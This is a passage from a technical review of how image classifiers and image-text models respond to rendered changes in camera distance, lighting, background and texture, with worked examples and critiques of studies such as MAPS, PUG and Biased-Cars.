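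If a model shown a picture of a strawberry gives "strawberry" a score of 9.0 and the next-highest label, "fig", a score of 7.5, the margin is 1.5. If moving the camera away changes the scores to 6.0 and 8.0, the margin becomes −2.0 and the model's answer is wrong. The margin shows whether the answer is right, as accuracy does, and also how close the decision was. A change that lowers every score equally affects neither the margin nor the model's answer.

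The team then standardised the nine settings and the margin, expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. For each model and mesh, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from the settings. A setting's coefficient is the predicted change in the margin, in standard deviations, when that setting rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

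Suppose the coefficient for camera distance is −0.5 (an invented figure) and the margin has a standard deviation of 3 points. Distances spread evenly from 1 to 8 units have an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 2. Moving the camera from 4.5 to 6.5 units, or about one standard deviation, lowers the predicted margin by about 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. A model with an average margin of 1 point at 4.5 units would then average −0.5 points at 6.5 units.

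Latin hypercube sampling leaves the factors almost uncorrelated, so each coefficient is roughly the correlation between that factor and the margin. A coefficient of −0.5 for distance therefore means that distance accounts for about 25% of the variation in the margin.

Some of the angles wrap around, so a roll of 359 degrees is almost the same as a roll of 1 degree. The team therefore entered the cosine and sine of each such angle as two separate settings, then took the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients. Coefficients of −0.3 and 0.4, for example, give 0.5. The result is never negative, so it measures how much roll matters but not which angles are best.

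A linear equation can also miss a strong effect. If a model does well on level views but badly from directly above and directly below, the two ends of the range cancel out and the linear coefficient for elevation is close to zero. The team's second equation, a polynomial, therefore includes both the terms for pairs of factors and the square of each setting, which can describe a rise and fall.

The team scored each factor by adding the absolute values of all the coefficients involving it in the polynomial equation. Each extra term can only increase this total, so many small random errors could make interactions look more important than they are.

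### Distance and elevation

Camera distance had the largest average coefficient in the linear analysis, and margins consistently fell as distance increased. Camera roll, background saturation and camera elevation also had considerable effects, while the three lighting factors mattered less. In the polynomial analysis, elevation had a strong squared effect, and margins fell steeply towards the highest and lowest views.

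Galella and colleagues report that distance and elevation were among the top three predictors in all 20 models. This claim probably refers to the polynomial analysis, since their summary of the linear results lists roll and saturation ahead of elevation.

The paper calls distance and elevation the "dominant drivers of recognition failure", which goes a little beyond what the regression measured. Its coefficients reflect changes in margin, even when those changes cause no new failures. A soccer ball whose margin falls from 10 to 4 is still classified correctly, and an eel whose margin falls from −3 to −5 was already misclassified. No model recognised the scarf in any of the sampled images, yet its margins can still vary with distance.

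The soccer ball was one of the easiest classes for all the models, and the eel was one of the hardest. This may be partly because a ball has the same outline from every direction, so roll and elevation hardly change it. A ball also fills much more of the picture than an eel scaled to the same reach.

The team suggests that ImageNet contains too few photographs taken from these distances and heights. This is plausible, but they did not measure the distances or heights in ImageNet. An object far from the camera also covers fewer pixels, so some information about it is lost regardless of what the model learned. Without results from people on the same images, we can't tell how many of the distant objects were still recognisable.

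### How the range affects the ranking

An object's width in the image is roughly inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so moving the camera from 1 to 8 units away makes the object about an eighth as wide and reduces its area about 64-fold. An object that spanned all 224 pixels of a MAPS image at distance 1 would span 28 pixels at distance 8, which is less than the width of two of ViT-B/16's 16-pixel patches.

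These tiny objects are common in the sample. In half of the images, the camera is more than 4.5 units away, so an object covers less than a twentieth of the area it would cover at 1 unit.

The other rendered tests shrink objects much less:

| Test | What changes | Largest area compared with smallest |
|---|---|---|
| PUG: ImageNet | Object scale, 0.5 to 1.6 | About 10 times |
| Ruiz and colleagues | Object scale, 0.2 to 1 | 25 times |
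| MAPS | Camera distance, 1 to 8 | About 64 times |

A wider range gives a factor a larger standardised coefficient even if the model responds in exactly the same way to each unit of change. Suppose each extra unit of distance lowers the margin by 1 point. Camera roll on its own gives the margin a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and all the factors except distance together give it one of 2 points. The coefficients then depend on the range of distances the researcher picks:

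| Range of distances | Coefficient for distance | Coefficient for roll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | −0.71 | 0.53 |
| 1 to 3 | −0.28 | 0.72 |

Both rows show the same model, but distance ranks first in one and roll ranks first in the other. The MAPS ranking therefore depends on these nine ranges as much as on the factors themselves.

The same applies to elevation. Its 180-degree range apparently runs from directly above the object to directly below it. If so, half of the images show the object from below, which is rare in photographs of furniture or vehicles. The coefficient would probably be smaller if elevations were limited to those of a standing photographer.

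Comparisons between models are safer, since all the models were tested on the same images. If one model has a larger coefficient for distance than another, the choice of range can't fully explain the difference, although a different range might have changed its size.

### Why light seems harmless in MAPS and disastrous in PUG

Changes in lighting had little effect in MAPS, but nearly every model did worst on the images that varied the lighting in PUG: ImageNet. The two tests changed different properties of the light.

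MAPS changes the direction and power of the light but not its colour. Reducing the power darkens red, green and blue together, so a banana stays yellower than its surroundings and most of its edges remain visible. The lamps in *PUG* differ in colour. A pure blue lamp gives out no red or green light, so unless there is another light in the scene, a banana looks almost black and the image loses two of its three colour channels. This changes the model's input much more than dimming the lamp does.

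The settings also differ. A MAPS object stands alone on a plain background, so its outline is easy to find even in poor light, whereas PUG's coloured lamps are in the more difficult Opera environment.

The two studies also report different quantities. PUG reports accuracy under the changed light, while a MAPS coefficient measures the effect of light relative to that of everything else that varies in the same images. When distance changes an object's area 64-fold, it causes so much of the variation in the margin that light can account for only a small share. A model could therefore lose several points of accuracy in dim light and still have a small coefficient for light power.

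The results therefore don't contradict each other. Two more sets of images would help explain the difference: MAPS objects under coloured lamps on a plain background, and PUG objects in the Opera under a white lamp that moves and dims.

### ConvNeXt groups with the transformers

Galella and colleagues also compared the models' complete sensitivity profiles. Each model's profile is a table of coefficients with a row for every object and a column for every factor. The distance between two models is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their tables' entries. If the tables had only two entries, −0.5 and 0.3 for one model and −0.4 and 0.1 for the other, the distance would be about 0.22. They then grouped the models that were closest together.

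AlexNet, the oldest, was far from all the others. The three ConvNeXt models were closer to the transformers than to the older convolutional networks. Galella and colleagues attribute this to ConvNeXt's design, which borrows several features from transformers. For instance, it starts by cutting the image into patches, and its filters cover a larger area than those of older networks. The researchers suggest that it is better to see the two families as a continuum of design choices than as opposites.

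However, the two groups also differ in accuracy, so the grouping might reflect how accurate the models are rather than how they work. The eight ConvNeXt and transformer models score between 79.66% and 84.06% on ImageNet, while the best of the twelve older networks scores 77.69%. Accuracy can't be the only influence, since ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet have almost the same ImageNet score but different profiles.

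A test on photographs makes accuracy a serious candidate. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, shrank ImageNet photographs and tested 20 classifiers from seven architectural families. For each model, he found the smallest image scale at which it kept a fixed share of its normal accuracy. He then fitted this equation:

smallest scale = 1.639 − 1.282 × accuracy on full-size images

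A model with 70% accuracy would need images at about 0.74 of full size, and one with 80% accuracy would need only 0.61. Accuracy explained 79% of the variation between models. Adding architectural family raised this to 86%, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.55).

This doesn't rule out an effect of architecture. The test included only one Swin model and one ViT, so it could easily have missed a real difference between families. Shrinking a whole photograph also differs from moving a camera away, because it shrinks the background along with the object.

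Differences in training might also explain the groups in MAPS. The ResNet-50 in MAPS scores 76.13% on ImageNet, while the one in PUG scores 81.5%, probably because PUG used a version trained with an improved procedure. Adding the better-trained ResNet-50 to the MAPS comparison would test this explanation. If it joined the ConvNeXt group, training would be a more likely explanation than architecture.

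### Five matched pairs in a virtual kitchen

Ruiz and colleagues dealt with both problems by comparing ConvNeXt only with Swin. ConvNeXt has a similar overall design to a transformer but is built entirely from convolutional layers, and its training methods are similar to Swin's. The models in each of the five pairs have nearly the same number of parameters and ImageNet accuracy. Swin is a somewhat unusual transformer, though, because it relates patches only within small windows that shift from layer to layer. According to *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026), this restores some of the local focus of a convolutional network. A comparison with a standard ViT might give different results.

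The team used ThreeDWorld to render 92 objects on a table in a kitchen, under 27 lighting environments. The objects belong to 17 ImageNet classes, with 15 pillows but only one microwave and one cowboy hat. The dataset has about 272,000 images, roughly 110 for each object in each lighting environment. In separate parts of the dataset, the team rotated the object, shrank it, moved the camera around it, raised the camera from level to overhead, or slid another object in front of it.

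The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and on all the kitchen images, with ConvNeXt first and Swin second in each cell. A top-5 answer is correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels. The last two pairs of models were also trained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger dataset.

| Pair | ImageNet, top-1 | Kitchen, top-1 | Kitchen, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 82.1% / 81.2% | 24.7% / 21.1% | 46.7% / 41.1% |
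| Small | 83.1% / 83.2% | 27.7% / 22.1% | 50.0% / 42.9% |
| Base | 83.8% / 83.5% | 23.5% / 22.7% | 50.2% / 45.2% |
| Base, 22k | 85.8% / 85.2% | 34.0% / 31.5% | 58.9% / 56.6% |
| Large, 22k | 86.6% / 86.3% | 43.1% / 36.3% | 67.6% / 61.4% |

ConvNeXt's top-1 accuracy was higher in every pair, by 0.8 to 6.8 points. The top-1 scores are low partly because "dining table" is also an ImageNet class, and a model that gives that answer isn't really wrong. Ruiz and colleagues therefore used top-5 scores for the rest of their analysis.

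ConvNeXt's higher accuracy might come from doing better on rendered kitchens in general rather than from being less sensitive to changes. The team therefore measured what share of the images a model got right in a favourable reference view it still got right after a change. Suppose ConvNeXt recognises 80 of 100 objects at first and 60 of those 80 after the change, while Swin recognises 60 at first and 45 of those 60 after. Both keep 75% of their correct answers, so they are equally robust by this measure.

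The measure isn't perfectly fair, because each model is tested on the objects it initially got right, and these differ between the two models. The model that got more right probably has more difficult objects in its set, which it is more likely to get wrong after a change. This would usually put ConvNeXt at a disadvantage, so it is unlikely to explain the tests where ConvNeXt did better.

### Which changes separated the pairs

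With objects at full size, the Large ConvNeXt reached a top-5 accuracy of 93.8% and the Large Swin reached 90.5%. As the objects shrank, ConvNeXt kept many more of its correct answers than Swin in the Small pair and in the two pairs with extra training data. In the Tiny and Base pairs, the two models behaved almost identically, with Swin slightly ahead on the smallest objects. Only three of the five pairs therefore support the paper's general claim that ConvNeXt is more robust to scale.

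Camera height gave a more consistent result. The reference view was from 45 degrees above the table, and both designs lost many correct answers when the camera moved to a level or overhead view. Every ConvNeXt model did better than its Swin counterpart in the overhead view, and the best of them, the Large model, kept about 73% of its correct answers. At lower angles the results were mixed, and the Small ConvNeXt did very badly.

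ConvNeXt also did better on average when the object turned on the spot, and its lead was larger when the camera circled the object. A circling camera changes the light on the visible side of the object, so Ruiz and colleagues infer that ConvNeXt is also more robust to lighting. But the part of the kitchen behind the object changes too, which could explain the larger lead.

When an obstacle was directly in front of the object, every Swin model kept more correct answers than its ConvNeXt counterpart. Swin's advantage was small or absent when the obstacle overlapped the object less. The three obstacles were a stone bookend, a red die and a green L-shaped block.

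A second experiment, on ImageNet photographs, supports this result. When the team deleted random patches, Swin was slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt while less than half of the picture was missing, and far more accurate beyond that. ConvNeXt still kept much of its accuracy with half of the patches gone. Other researchers had earlier found that older convolutional networks lost nearly all of their accuracy with about 40% of the patches gone. Much of the advantage those researchers found for transformers therefore came from comparing them with older convolutional networks.

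Swin's better results with obstacles may have causes besides linking the visible parts of an object. ConvNeXt's predictions changed more often when an obstacle appeared, even when the first prediction was wrong, and some wrong predictions became right. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that nearby objects influence ConvNeXt's predictions more than Swin's. The photograph experiment deleted patches without adding a new object, so it is better evidence that Swin handles missing information well.

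One sentence in the paper's supplement contradicts the main result by stating that Swin V2, a later version of Swin, is less robust to obstacles than ConvNeXt. This is probably a mistake, because the supplement elsewhere describes the obstacle results for the two versions of Swin as nearly identical.

### Comparing the two studies

Both studies found that convolutional networks and transformers do worse with small objects and extreme camera heights. The studies differ on level views. Galella and colleagues report the best margins around the middle of the elevation range, which they describe as more frontal, while Ruiz and colleagues found that a level view did much worse than one from 45 degrees. The method may explain part of this difference, because the squared term in the MAPS equation describes a curve with a single peak, which can't show a dip at the level view between two better angles.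 The objects matter too, since a plate or a frying pan seen from the side is only a thin strip.

Their results on ConvNeXt are also compatible. In MAPS, ConvNeXt falls near the transformers when the comparison includes models as old as AlexNet, and the matched pairs show smaller differences within that modern group. Other choices can matter more than whether a model is a convolutional network or a transformer. Training on ImageNet-22k raised accuracy in the kitchen by 10.5 points for ConvNeXt-Base and 8.8 for Swin-Base, while the two designs differed by at most 2.5 points at that size. In PUG: ImageNet, the transformers Swin and ViT-Base differed by 10 to 20 points.

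MAPS has no obstacles, so it can't confirm Swin's advantage on hidden objects. All the architectures in both studies date from 2022 or earlier, and all the models learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. The results may not apply to foundation models such as DINOv2, which use transformers but learn from far more images.

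## Can a network handle combinations it never saw in training?

When an ImageNet classifier fails on an elephant in a museum, researchers can't easily tell whether its training photographs included a similar scene. If they use rendered images for training as well as testing, they know exactly what the network has seen. They can leave one background, or one pairing of animal and background, out of the training set and measure how well the network classifies images that contain it.

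### Unseen values and unseen combinations

Suppose a network's training images show elephants on a road, penguins on a road, and penguins in a museum. An elephant in the museum is an unseen combination, because the network has seen elephants and the museum, but never together. If no training image showed the museum, the museum would be an unseen value.

Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations compositional generalisation. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) defines it by requiring that the training and test images share no combinations. For example, a small blue cube is a valid test case if no training image shows one. But a training set without any blue objects would also meet this requirement, and blue would then be an unseen value. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) avoids this problem by including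 every value in at least one training combination.

Some unseen combinations are further from the training images than others. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) counts how many factors separate a test combination from the nearest training combination. If the training images show large red cubes, small red spheres and large blue spheres, a small red cube is one factor away and a small blue cube is two factors away.

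### Withholding parts of PUG: Animals

Bordes and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to name the 70 animals in PUG: Animals. Because the dataset has a full factorial design, they could withhold any background, size or texture and test the networks on the withheld images. After 100 epochs (passes through the training images), each network named the animal correctly in more than 99% of the training images, compared with about 1.4% for random guessing.

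A network trained on images with 50 backgrounds correctly labelled about 80% of the images with the other 14. The 3D models, sizes, angles and textures were the same as in training, so the new backgrounds alone caused the errors. The result doesn't show whether the network would recognise a different elephant, because the dataset has only one.

Accuracy was much lower with 30 training backgrounds and 34 test backgrounds. This may be because the network saw less variety, fewer images, or both. Each background has 3,360 images, so the training set shrank from 168,000 images to 100,800.

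Some backgrounds also resemble each other, such as the museum and the two galleries. If the team chose the withheld backgrounds at random, a withheld background that closely resembled one other would have had that similar background in the training set 79% of the time with 50 training backgrounds, but 48% of the time with 30. The larger training set may therefore have made the test backgrounds more familiar.

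A network trained only on medium-sized animals did well on small and large ones, but a network trained only on small animals did worse on medium and large ones. This may be partly because medium is closer to both extremes. A large animal is 1.3 times as wide as a medium one but almost 1.9 times as wide as a small one. Small animals also give a network less detail to learn from.

For texture, a network trained only on grass-covered animals overfitted much more than one trained on animals with their normal skin, meaning that it did much worse on textures it hadn't seen. This is surprising because the network has to tell grass-covered animals apart by shape, which should help with any texture. Perhaps it learned to find an animal's outline by looking for the edge of the grass, which wouldn't work on an animal covered in asphalt.

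### Why did showing more backgrounds lower accuracy?

Bordes and colleagues also trained networks on images in which 10 or 20 randomly chosen animals appeared on every background. The other animals still appeared on only some backgrounds during training, and the test showed them on the withheld ones. The networks had therefore already seen the withheld backgrounds, and only their combinations with the tested animals were new.

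*PUG* reports that showing the network some animals on every background lowered accuracy, and it doesn't explain why. The extra data should have made the test easier, because with 50 ordinary training backgrounds and 10 fully shown animals, the network trains on 6,720 more images and on all 64 backgrounds.

The extra images may have taught the network a misleading cue, though this is an inference, not a finding of the paper. If the museum is one of the 14 withheld backgrounds, for example, it appears in training only with the 10 fully shown animals, so the network can learn to rule out the other 60 whenever it sees the museum. In the test, every animal in the museum is one of those 60, so the cue is always wrong. A network that has never seen the museum can't have learned this cue.

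Detectors trained on real images make a similar mistake. *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) found that the object detector YOLO associated backgrounds with particular animals. If a scene appeared in the training images of bears but not in those of deer, YOLO could label a deer in a similar scene as a bear. Other detectors made this mistake less often but were more likely to miss the animal.

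Anyone who repeats the PUG experiment could test the explanation by checking which animals the network names when it is wrong. If the errors had nothing to do with the background, about 14% of them should name one of the 10 fully shown animals, since these make up 10 of the 69 possible wrong labels. A much higher share on the withheld backgrounds would support the explanation. The comparison should also include errors on familiar backgrounds, because the 10 animals have 28% more training images than the others, which could make the network favour their labels on any background.

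If this explanation is right, accuracy should also recover as more animals appear on every background. The museum background lets the network rule out 60 animals when 10 appear on every background, but only 20 when 50 do. Bordes and colleagues tried only 0, 10 and 20, which is too narrow a range to test this well.

### Why texture gave the opposite result

Showing at least 10 animals in every texture during training improved accuracy on the other animals. This seems at first to contradict the explanation for backgrounds, because if only 10 animals ever appear covered in grass, grass should also become a misleading cue for those 10.

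The difference may lie in what the network had already learned. In the background experiment, every animal appeared on at least 30 backgrounds, so training already encouraged the network to ignore them. Adding a few more could help only a little, and the harm from the misleading cue could outweigh that benefit.

In the texture experiment, most animals appeared with only one texture, so a network could recognise a zebra by its stripes and learn little about its shape. When 10 animals appear in four textures, the network has to find features that don't depend on texture, and these may also help it recognise the other 60 animals. This benefit could outweigh the harm from the cue.

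This account was made to fit both results, so they can't confirm it. A better test would be to train a network on a single background and then show 10 animals on all 64. If the account is right, the extra backgrounds should help in this case, as the extra textures did.

### Cars seen from new angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues studied unseen combinations more systematically in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022). In one of their examples, a network has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side. They asked whether it could recognise the Thunderbird from the side and also identify the viewpoint.

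For these tests, they built Biased-Cars, a set of about 15,000 images of five car models in a virtual city. They laid out the city in CityEngine, a program for designing 3D cities, and used Blender to place the cars and set the camera. The images vary in paint colour, lighting, distance and background, and trees or pedestrians sometimes hide part of the car. The viewpoints cover a quarter turn, from front to side, divided into five 18-degree ranges.

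Five cars and five viewpoints give 25 combinations. The team withheld five of them, with each car and each viewpoint appearing in exactly one withheld combination. They trained networks from scratch on different numbers of the remaining 20 combinations, always with 3,400 images in total. A network trained on 10 combinations had 340 images of each, and one trained on all 20 had 170 of each. The team tested the networks on 800 images of the withheld combinations.

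Accuracy on the withheld combinations rose substantially as the number of training combinations increased. The total number of training images stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the greater variety of combinations. Accuracy on new images of familiar combinations fell somewhat, probably because the network was trained on fewer examples of each.

The team also checked whether extra training combinations helped only because they included viewpoints closer to the withheld ones. They added the closest viewpoints first, then increasingly distant ones. Accuracy still rose, so closeness can't explain the improvement. The PUG background experiment didn't include this check.

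Training on more combinations also helped networks handle car models and viewpoints absent from the training images. They got better at judging the viewpoint of four new car models, and at recognising the original five from angles between the side and the back. The main results also held for photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, so they don't depend on rendering.

The cue explanation also fits these results, because adding combinations weakens the misleading cue. If each car appears from only one viewpoint, the viewpoint alone identifies the car, but if each car appears from four of the five viewpoints, the viewpoint rules out only one car.

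### Neurons that respond to one thing

Madan and colleagues compared two ways of learning to identify a car's model and viewpoint. The "shared" design used one network for both tasks, with separate layers only at the end, while the "separate" design used a network for each task. The shared design did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate design did much better on unseen ones. The separate networks kept this advantage even with an eighth as many neurons in total, so size doesn't explain it.

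The proposed mechanism is specialisation. A neuron that helps to recognise the Thunderbird from a new angle should respond strongly to Thunderbirds (selectivity) and respond about equally from every viewpoint (invariance). For a neuron that responds mainly to one car, with responses scaled from 0 to 1, the team calculated:

selectivity = (average for preferred car − average for other cars) ÷ (sum of the two averages)

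invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest response to preferred car across viewpoints)

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

Suppose one neuron's responses to the Thunderbird from the five viewpoints are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and its average response to other cars is 0.2. Its selectivity is 0.6 and its invariance is 0.7, so its specialisation is about 0.65. A second neuron's responses are 1.0 from four viewpoints and 0 from the fifth, so it can't help recognise a Thunderbird from the fifth viewpoint. Its selectivity is also 0.6, but its invariance and specialisation are both 0.

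Specialisation, like accuracy, rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in the separate networks. A shared network has to keep information about both tasks, which may make it harder for its neurons to ignore either one. But Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Training on more combinations might improve accuracy in some other way and make neurons more specialised as a side effect.

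*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021) trained networks on some objects in every orientation and others in only a few, a design much like PUG's. It found evidence that invariance explains which new orientations a network can handle. For orientations included in training, accuracy was near its maximum whether invariance was high or low.

*Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021) changes invariance directly by adding a penalty during training when two images of the same category produce different responses in a middle layer. Comparing networks trained with and without such a penalty tests cause and effect better than a correlation does, although the penalty may also change other things.

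### More combinations or more images?

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50 from scratch on several controlled datasets, including PUG. They considered two factors at a time and varied the number of values and the number of combinations each value appeared in. More images of the same combinations didn't improve accuracy on unseen ones, but more values and more combinations did. With little variety, the networks relied on misleading features, as the cue explanation would predict.

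They also proved that very few combinations can be enough if a network's embeddings have a simple additive structure. In such a network, the embedding of an elephant in a museum is the sum of an elephant part and a museum part. It can therefore be worked out from three familiar scenes:

elephant in museum = elephant on road + penguin in museum − penguin on road

Under this condition, seeing each value in two combinations is enough. For ten animals and ten backgrounds, that means 20 of the 100 combinations. In the experiments, however, the additive structure appeared only when the training images were already very varied, so 20 combinations may not be enough in practice.

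Uselis and colleagues deliberately favoured the networks by using the test images to choose the best version of each one, so accuracy on unseen combinations would probably be lower in ordinary use. Replacing ResNet-50 with a transformer didn't help.

Image generators show a similar pattern. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* trained generators on 5,000 to 15,000 images of four shapes in eight colours. The number of combinations mattered more than the number of images. When training included 75% of the 32 combinations, the generators produced the right shape and colour for every withheld combination. This is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because drawing a blue cube is a different task from recognising one.

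*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* withholds three kinds of combination from a set of 43,520 PUG images. It names PUG: Animals as the source, but its description of the images (32 animals, 10 backgrounds, two animals per image) fits PUG: SPAR much better.

| Withheld combinations | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 11,520 | 32,000 |
| Animal and texture | 27,520 | 16,000 |
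| One animal and another | 21,760 | 21,760 |

These splits are useful for comparing two models on the same kind of combination. They are less useful for deciding whether background or texture is harder for one model, because the background split withholds almost three quarters of the images, while the texture split withholds just over a third. A lower score on backgrounds could mean that the model saw fewer combinations in training.

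## How do image and text embeddings move when one factor changes?

When the background behind a penguin changes from a village square to a restaurant, accuracy measures only whether the model still recognises the penguin. To see what the change did inside the model, researchers look at its embeddings. An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent an image or a caption. CLIP ViT-B/32, for example, uses 512 numbers. Models like CLIP place images and captions in the same space, so researchers can also compare an image with a caption.

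Bordes and colleagues used PUG: Animals to test whether nine such models are equivariant, meaning that changing a given factor moves the embedding in a predictable direction.

### Subtracting one embedding from another

Two images of a penguin might differ only in the background, with one set in the village square and the other in the restaurant. Subtracting the first image's embedding from the second's gives a difference vector, which shows how the embedding moved. Images of a cat in the same two places give another difference vector. If the two vectors are parallel, the change of background moved both embeddings in the same direction, though possibly by different distances.

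The measure is the cosine similarity of the two difference vectors:

cosine similarity = (d₁ · d₂) ÷ (length of d₁ × length of d₂)

The dot product d₁ · d₂ multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. Here is an invented example with two numbers per embedding:

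| Animal | Village square | Restaurant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | (1, 2) | (4, 6) | (3, 4) |
| Cat | (2, 0) | (6, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Horse | (0, 5) | (4, 2) | (4, −3) |

Each difference has a length of 5. The penguin and the cat score (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ 25 = 0.96, so their embeddings moved in almost the same direction. The penguin and the horse score (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) ÷ 25 = 0. If the cat's embedding had moved by only (0.4, 0.3), its score with the penguin would still be 0.96, because the cosine does not depend on length.

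This tests the additive structure described in the previous section. In a perfectly additive embedding, the animal part cancels in the subtraction, so every animal gives the same arrow and the score is 1.

### Scores for nine image-text models

The nine models were five versions of CLIP, a CLIP variant called NegCLIP, Flava, BLIP and X-VLM. The team wrote a caption for each image from a template, such as "A photo of a big sized penguin textured with grass on a restaurant background". The captions don't mention the camera angle, so the team used only images from one angle to measure the other factors. It compared image arrows with each other, caption arrows with each other, and each image arrow with the matching caption arrow. The table gives the average and spread across the models.

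| Arrows compared | Background | Texture | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with image | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| Caption with caption | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Image with its caption | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |

If each arrow combines a part common to all the animals with a part specific to one animal, and the specific parts are unrelated to each other, then the average cosine is the fraction of the squared length that comes from the common part. For images, this fraction would be 78% for a change of background but only 6% for a change of size.

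The comparison between factors isn't quite even. *PUG* paired the arrows at random, according to its appendix. Two arrows for a background change always share both backgrounds, but about 97% of random pairs for a size change share neither the animal nor the background. One arrow might come from a penguin growing in a village square and the other from a cat growing in a library. A larger animal also hides more of the background, so part of the inconsistency may come from the scenery. Pairing only images with the same background would remove this problem, and the dataset has the images needed.

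The same problem may affect the results for camera angle, for which the image embeddings showed little or no equivariance. Turning the camera brings a different part of the scene into view, and what comes into view differs between a museum and a beach.

### What a low score can mean

A score of 0.06 for size could mean that the models largely ignore size, in which case the arrows would be very short and their directions would reflect incidental details. It could also mean that size matters a great deal but moves a penguin's embedding one way and a cat's another. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, because a classifier could name both animals correctly at every size in either case. The lengths of the arrows would help, but *PUG* reports only their directions.

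Size may also have a consistent effect that is small compared with the individual effects. Suppose the common part of each arrow has a length of 0.25 and the individual part a length of 1. The average cosine is then 0.25² ÷ (0.25² + 1²), or about 0.06. But if the individual part is spread evenly over 100 directions, its length along the common direction is only about 0.1, less than the common part's 0.25. A simple classifier using only that direction might still predict size fairly well. A low cosine therefore doesn't mean that information about size is missing or hard to extract.

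### Why the captions score higher

The captions follow a template, so changing the background changes the same few words in the same place for every animal. This may be a large part of why the caption scores are high, and more varied sentences could lower them.

Bordes and colleagues also point out that the models' embeddings all have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere, but the cosine compares straight arrows as if the space were flat. Two travellers who set off due east from points on the equator a quarter of the way around the globe from each other are making the same kind of move, but straight arrows along their paths are at right angles and score 0. If the travellers start a few kilometres apart, the arrows are nearly parallel. Captions written from one template may have embeddings close together, so the curvature may lower their scores less than the images' scores. Curvature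 is a less convincing explanation for the gap between background and size within the images, because those scores come from the same set of embeddings.

*I Can't Believe There's No Images!* (2022), an earlier case study, also found that caption embeddings shifted more consistently than image embeddings when an animal's species or position changed. It used only four image-caption pairs and suggests that the images also differed in other ways, such as the animals' appearance or the background. Rendering removes most of these accidental differences, yet the gap persists in PUG: Animals, so the differences are unlikely to fully explain it.

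### Why images and captions move apart

The low scores between images and their own captions are a problem for editing image embeddings with words. Adding the difference between the "restaurant" and "village square" caption embeddings to the image embedding of a penguin in a village square would not produce the embedding of the restaurant image.

Matching images with captions requires less alignment between the arrows. CLIP scores a caption by the dot product of its embedding with the image's. Let v be the image arrow and u the caption arrow for a move from the village to the restaurant. The move changes the restaurant caption's lead over the village caption by exactly v · u. Any positive cosine between the arrows therefore shifts the scores towards the right caption, and a cosine of 0.22 may be enough to change the answer. The cosine for size is 0.04, which gives a much weaker shift unless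 the arrows are long.

This fits with a separate test of size words. *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model, could match descriptions such as "small" or "big" objects with one of four images. Both did only modestly better than the 25% expected from guessing, as did a model trained on infant-scale data. But the infant-trained models were better than the web-trained ones at distinguishing sizes using images alone, so a model can represent size visually without connecting it reliably to words.

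### Would raw pixels pass the test?

Changing the background alters most of the pixels, and in nearly the same way for every animal. The high background score might therefore come from the images rather than from anything the models learned.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the penguin and the cat each cover 20% of the picture, and their outlines overlap enough that together they cover 30%. If we ignore the new light on the animals, moving from the village square to the restaurant changes 80% of the pixels in each picture, and 70% of the pixels change identically in both. If all the changes are about equally large, the cosine of the two pixel differences is 0.70 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.88, which is higher than the models' 0.78.

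A change of texture affects only the animals, which overlap on 10% of the picture. The pixel score could be at most about 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5, and would be lower in practice because feathers and fur already look different. A change of size mainly affects the pixels around each animal's outline, where there is little overlap. Raw pixels would therefore probably give the same order as the models: background, texture, size.

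This means the scores need a baseline, though it doesn't show that the models merely copy the pixels. The same calculation on raw pixels, or on a network with random weights, would show how much consistency exists before any training, but *PUG* reports neither.

### A comparison with an untrained network

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ran a related test on models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. Their baseline was a CLIP-type network with random weights. They used 39,168 images from PUG: Animals, along with dSprites and MPI3D, two datasets of simpler objects.

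To find the "museum" part of the embeddings, the team averaged the embeddings of all the museum images and subtracted the overall average. It did the same for every animal, size and texture. It then added the matching parts to predict each embedding and calculated R², the share of the variation between embeddings that these sums explain.

A dominant factor can inflate this score too. In one of the team's invented examples, the embeddings contained no information about the second of two factors, yet R² was 0.991 because the first factor accounted for nearly all the variation. The team therefore whitened the embeddings, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, which lowered the score to 0.564. The score stayed above 0.5, presumably because the first factor still accounted for one of the two directions, so even a whitened score needs a baseline.

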